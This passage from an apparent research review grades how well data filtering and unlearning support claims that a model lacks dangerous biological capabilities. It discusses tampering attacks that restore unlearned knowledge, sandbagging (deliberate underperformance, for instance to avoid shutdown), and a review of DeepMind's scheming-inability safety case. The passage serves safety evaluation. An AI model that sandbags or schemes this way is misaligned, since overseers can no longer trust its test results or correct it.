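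Deleted modules, distillation into fresh weights and *DETER* do not fit neatly into one column. The exclusion column is the best guide to what the models they produce can do, but their training involved hazardous text, so their developers have to rely more on tests.

### Grading the argument from exclusion

A developer who cites data exclusion as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to show that the filter removed the relevant text, that nothing reintroduced it later, and that the capability depended on it.

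Developers can measure how well a filter worked. The claim that it removed the target data can be strong when the data has reliable labels, as protein sequences do, but is only moderately strong for web text. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a favourable test, but may still have missed hundreds of thousands in the training data. A developer should report the filter's errors on a sample of the real training text, along with the finished model's scores.

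Researchers have studied much less whether later training reintroduces the excluded knowledge. New text enters a model through midtraining, examples written for post-training, and the outputs of other models. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the midtraining text but stopped before instruction tuning, so their results do not show whether a filtered model still lacks the excluded knowledge after a company has turned it into a product.

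The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several steps between filtering the pretraining text and producing the final model. Beam's developer removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from that text, and plans to detect individual harms in future. It then trained two teacher models, one for general ability and one for safety, and distilled both into a single student model. The filter did not target biology, so it could not support a claim that the model lacks dangerous biological capabilities. If the filter had targeted biology, the claim would also have to cover the data used to train both teachers and the text they produced for the student.

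A filter can catch a hazardous fact that a teacher model writes out, but influence that leaves no visible trace is harder to catch. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a teacher's disposition can reach a student even after the harmful actions are filtered out of the teacher's data. It also cites earlier work in which traits passed between different families of models. These experiments concerned traits, though, and a long list of exact facts is probably much harder to pass on through unrelated text. A developer can reduce the doubt by using only teachers trained on equally filtered data, but a small company that distils from another company's model usually has no way to check how that model's training data was filtered.

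*No Safe Dose* (2026) shows that later training can undo some of the benefit of filtering in image generation. Fine-tuning one fully filtered model raised its rate of unsafe images by 9.4 percentage points. The paper concludes that developers should treat this kind of safety as a "starting point that post-training can erode". The premise that nothing brought the excluded text back is therefore poorly documented, even though a developer controls most of the relevant data and could keep a full record.

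A model plausibly needs the excluded text to learn specialised facts that appear in few documents, but probably doesn't need it to learn persuasion, which it can learn from almost anything. *No Safe Dose* reports a counterexample in which image generators still sometimes produced unsafe images after the researchers removed every training image that any of their automatic judges flagged as suspicious. The rate was 23.1 per cent for a model trained on filtered photographs from the web. An image generator can presumably assemble an unsafe picture from harmless parts. A virology fact is less likely to emerge that way, but protein models learned a good deal about viral proteins from the proteins of other organisms.

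*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* proved that even if all these premises hold, they do not establish a minimum for the resources needed to teach the model the subject.

### Grading the argument from removal

The argument from removal depends almost entirely on whether the tests would have found any remaining knowledge. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways tests can miss it. Testers may not try hard enough, which the paper calls prosaic underelicitation. To rule this out, testers should improve the prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it, and continue until further effort brings little gain. The system may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can, for example to avoid being shut down.

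*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers can accidentally cause underperformance similar to sandbagging when they use a shallow unlearning method. The model needs no plan to deceive anyone, because it scores badly on a subject after its developer trained it until it did. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when the only concern is misuse by people, but this is too reassuring for an unlearned model.

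The same paper describes a risk in training a model to stop refusing before testing what it knows. If that training targets only explicit refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead, which testers could mistake for ignorance.

Fine-tuning on the task itself is a better check. *Safety Cases* calls supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked demonstrations, the gold standard for inability arguments. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence when it fails, because it strengthens successful behaviour only after the model has produced some. But supervised fine-tuning can also miss a capability if the examples are too few or too similar, or if they demonstrate an approach that does not suit the model when another would have worked. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws.

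Both papers therefore recommend a margin of safety. Testers can try easier versions of a task, and if the model fails even those, a better attack would have to improve the model a great deal to make it dangerous. For an unlearned model, this margin means little unless testers measure it after tampering. The circuit-broken model in the table looked far from dangerous when it scored 28 per cent, but its score rose to 66 per cent after tampering.

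Most of the unlearning methods that researchers have attacked do not support the claim that a model lacks a capability, because tampering revealed capabilities that prompt tests had missed. Distillation into fresh weights is the most promising exception, but the evidence for it comes mainly from small models.

### Why a low score means more for a filtered model

A filtered model and an unlearned model can get the same low score, yet the score is much better evidence of ignorance for the filtered one. A method from an outside review of a real inability argument helps explain why. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers asked of each piece of evidence whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For a low test score, the comparison is

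strength of evidence = P(low score | knowledge absent) / P(low score | knowledge present)

Suppose a model without the knowledge scores low 95 per cent of the time. A model that learned the subject from text the filter missed would rarely score low, since nothing in training taught it to do badly, so suppose it does so 10 per cent of the time. A low score is then 9.5 times as likely if the knowledge is absent (0.95 / 0.10), and someone who began with even odds should become about 90 per cent confident that it is absent after seeing one.

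An unlearned model that still had the knowledge would probably score low too, because its developer trained it to. If the chance of that low score is 90 per cent, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and confidence rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Barrett and colleagues avoided such figures because people would disagree about them, but the gap between the two cases does not depend much on the exact values. A low score after fine-tuning on unrelated text would be more informative about the unlearned model, because suppressed knowledge tends to return after such training.

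A commercial developer that adds refusal training to a filtered model may be unable to tell whether a low score on a capability test comes from the filtering or the refusal training. It should test the base model before adding refusal training and keep the results.

Exclusion has a second advantage because the training record is evidence about the cause of the model's ignorance, and this evidence doesn't depend on the model showing its full ability in a test. Barrett and colleagues argue that developers need such evidence. They note that in aviation and nuclear power, nobody accepts tests of the finished product as sufficient without evidence about how the organisation designed and built it. They add that safety-critical engineering may require failure rates of around one in a billion. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its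 failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

A training record can't prove that a model lacks a capability, because it shows what went into the model and not what the model learned. A protein model trained without any viral proteins predicted the effects of influenza mutations about as well as the same model trained on unfiltered data. Even with a flawless record of the exclusion, its developers would have needed a test to discover that the model was no worse at this task.

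Outsiders also have to trust the record. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer with confidential evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it. For data exclusion, that evidence could include the filter's code and threshold, and samples of the documents it kept and removed.

### Defeaters from the review of DeepMind's case

The case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming because that would require both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation, which tests suggested the model lacked. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Scheming has little to do with biology, but several of their objections apply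 directly there too.

They found that DeepMind's main claim was too broad. DeepMind claimed that a model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but the evidence covered only scheming during use inside the company. A developer makes the same mistake if it filters out text related to WMDP-Bio and then announces that the model cannot help with biological weapons. The claim should mention the proxy and the resources that the testers withheld.

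Another objection is that a model without situational awareness might not need it, because the relevant information could come from its prompt, its memory of earlier sessions, or tools with too much access. This is the open-book problem again. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the whole deployed system, including its tools and memory, or limiting the claim to the bare model.

The reviewers also counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file. WMDP-Bio has similarly limited coverage, since another thousand recall questions would not show whether a model can troubleshoot an experiment.

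Barrett and colleagues concluded that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in use. Most of the evidence in this field likewise gives moderate support to claims about the tested tasks and weak support to claims about actual use. The *Deep Ignorance* scores, for example, are good evidence that the filtered models could not recall proxy facts unaided, but weak evidence about whether they could help with real laboratory work.

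DeepMind had already listed several of the defeaters, including the possibility that low scores reflected sandbagging or poor testing. The reviewers objected that it had neither resolved them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. This may be a little harsh, because they judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. They had limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to make such a decision or had published it as research.

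The reviewers also asked when the claim would expire. DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors for up to four months, but the reviewers noted that developers are actively trying to improve many of the abilities that the model must lack for the argument to hold. This is less of a problem for data exclusion, because a company can keep withholding virology text from each new model. But the company will also keep improving general reasoning and the use of search tools, which help a model make up for the missing text.

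### Two claims written out in full

The weakly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model is a good test of how much a developer of an open-weight model can say. The strongest sentence that its evidence supports is roughly this:

> Without relevant documents or a search tool, this model cannot answer completion-style questions on proxy biology better than chance. Fine-tuning it by the tested methods on up to 305 million tokens of specialist papers, costing about $50 in computing, cannot bring it up to the level of an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

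Most of the qualifications exclude a particular experiment that would otherwise refute the claim. The first words exclude the open-book test, in which the filtered models did well. "By the tested methods" excludes an attack that rewrites the weights before fine-tuning, which raised the strongly filtered model's final accuracy by 8.7 points. Anyone making this claim today should also run the newer attack.

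The budget excludes the cost of finding the papers, because one skilled person could collect them and share them with everyone else. The evidence also doesn't support any claim about a $500 budget, because nobody has reported a run that long on these models.

The comparison with an unfiltered model is the weakest part of the sentence. It shows that filtering made a difference, but a very capable model could perform worse than its unfiltered counterpart and still be dangerous. The *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak for this to matter much. A company releasing a stronger open model would need to set an absolute limit, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls a capability red line, and show that the model stays well below it after fine-tuning. The company should also leave a larger margin for future attacks than it would for a closed model. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can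 take an open model offline once people have copied it.

For a closed model, take the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues treated with circuit breaking, and imagine that its developer had never released the weights. The strongest sentence would be something like this:

> As long as the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, someone using the five tested kinds of prompt attack cannot raise this model's score on WMDP-Bio above about 28 per cent.

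This is a control claim because it depends on the developer protecting the weights. Without that condition the claim is false, since brief tampering restored nearly all of the model's score. The claim therefore wouldn't support a strict inability argument, with or without the condition.

The claim holds only for circuit breaking, because an optimised prompt defeated RMU. It also doesn't cover documents supplied in the prompt, which Che and colleagues did not test. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking stopped such documents from helping the model, but the base model was different, so the developer would have to repeat the open-book test before extending the claim to cover them.

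Finally, the claim should name an exact version of the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that companies often build products on another company's language model, which its owner may update without telling them. If that happens, a claim made only days earlier might be about a version that is no longer in use.
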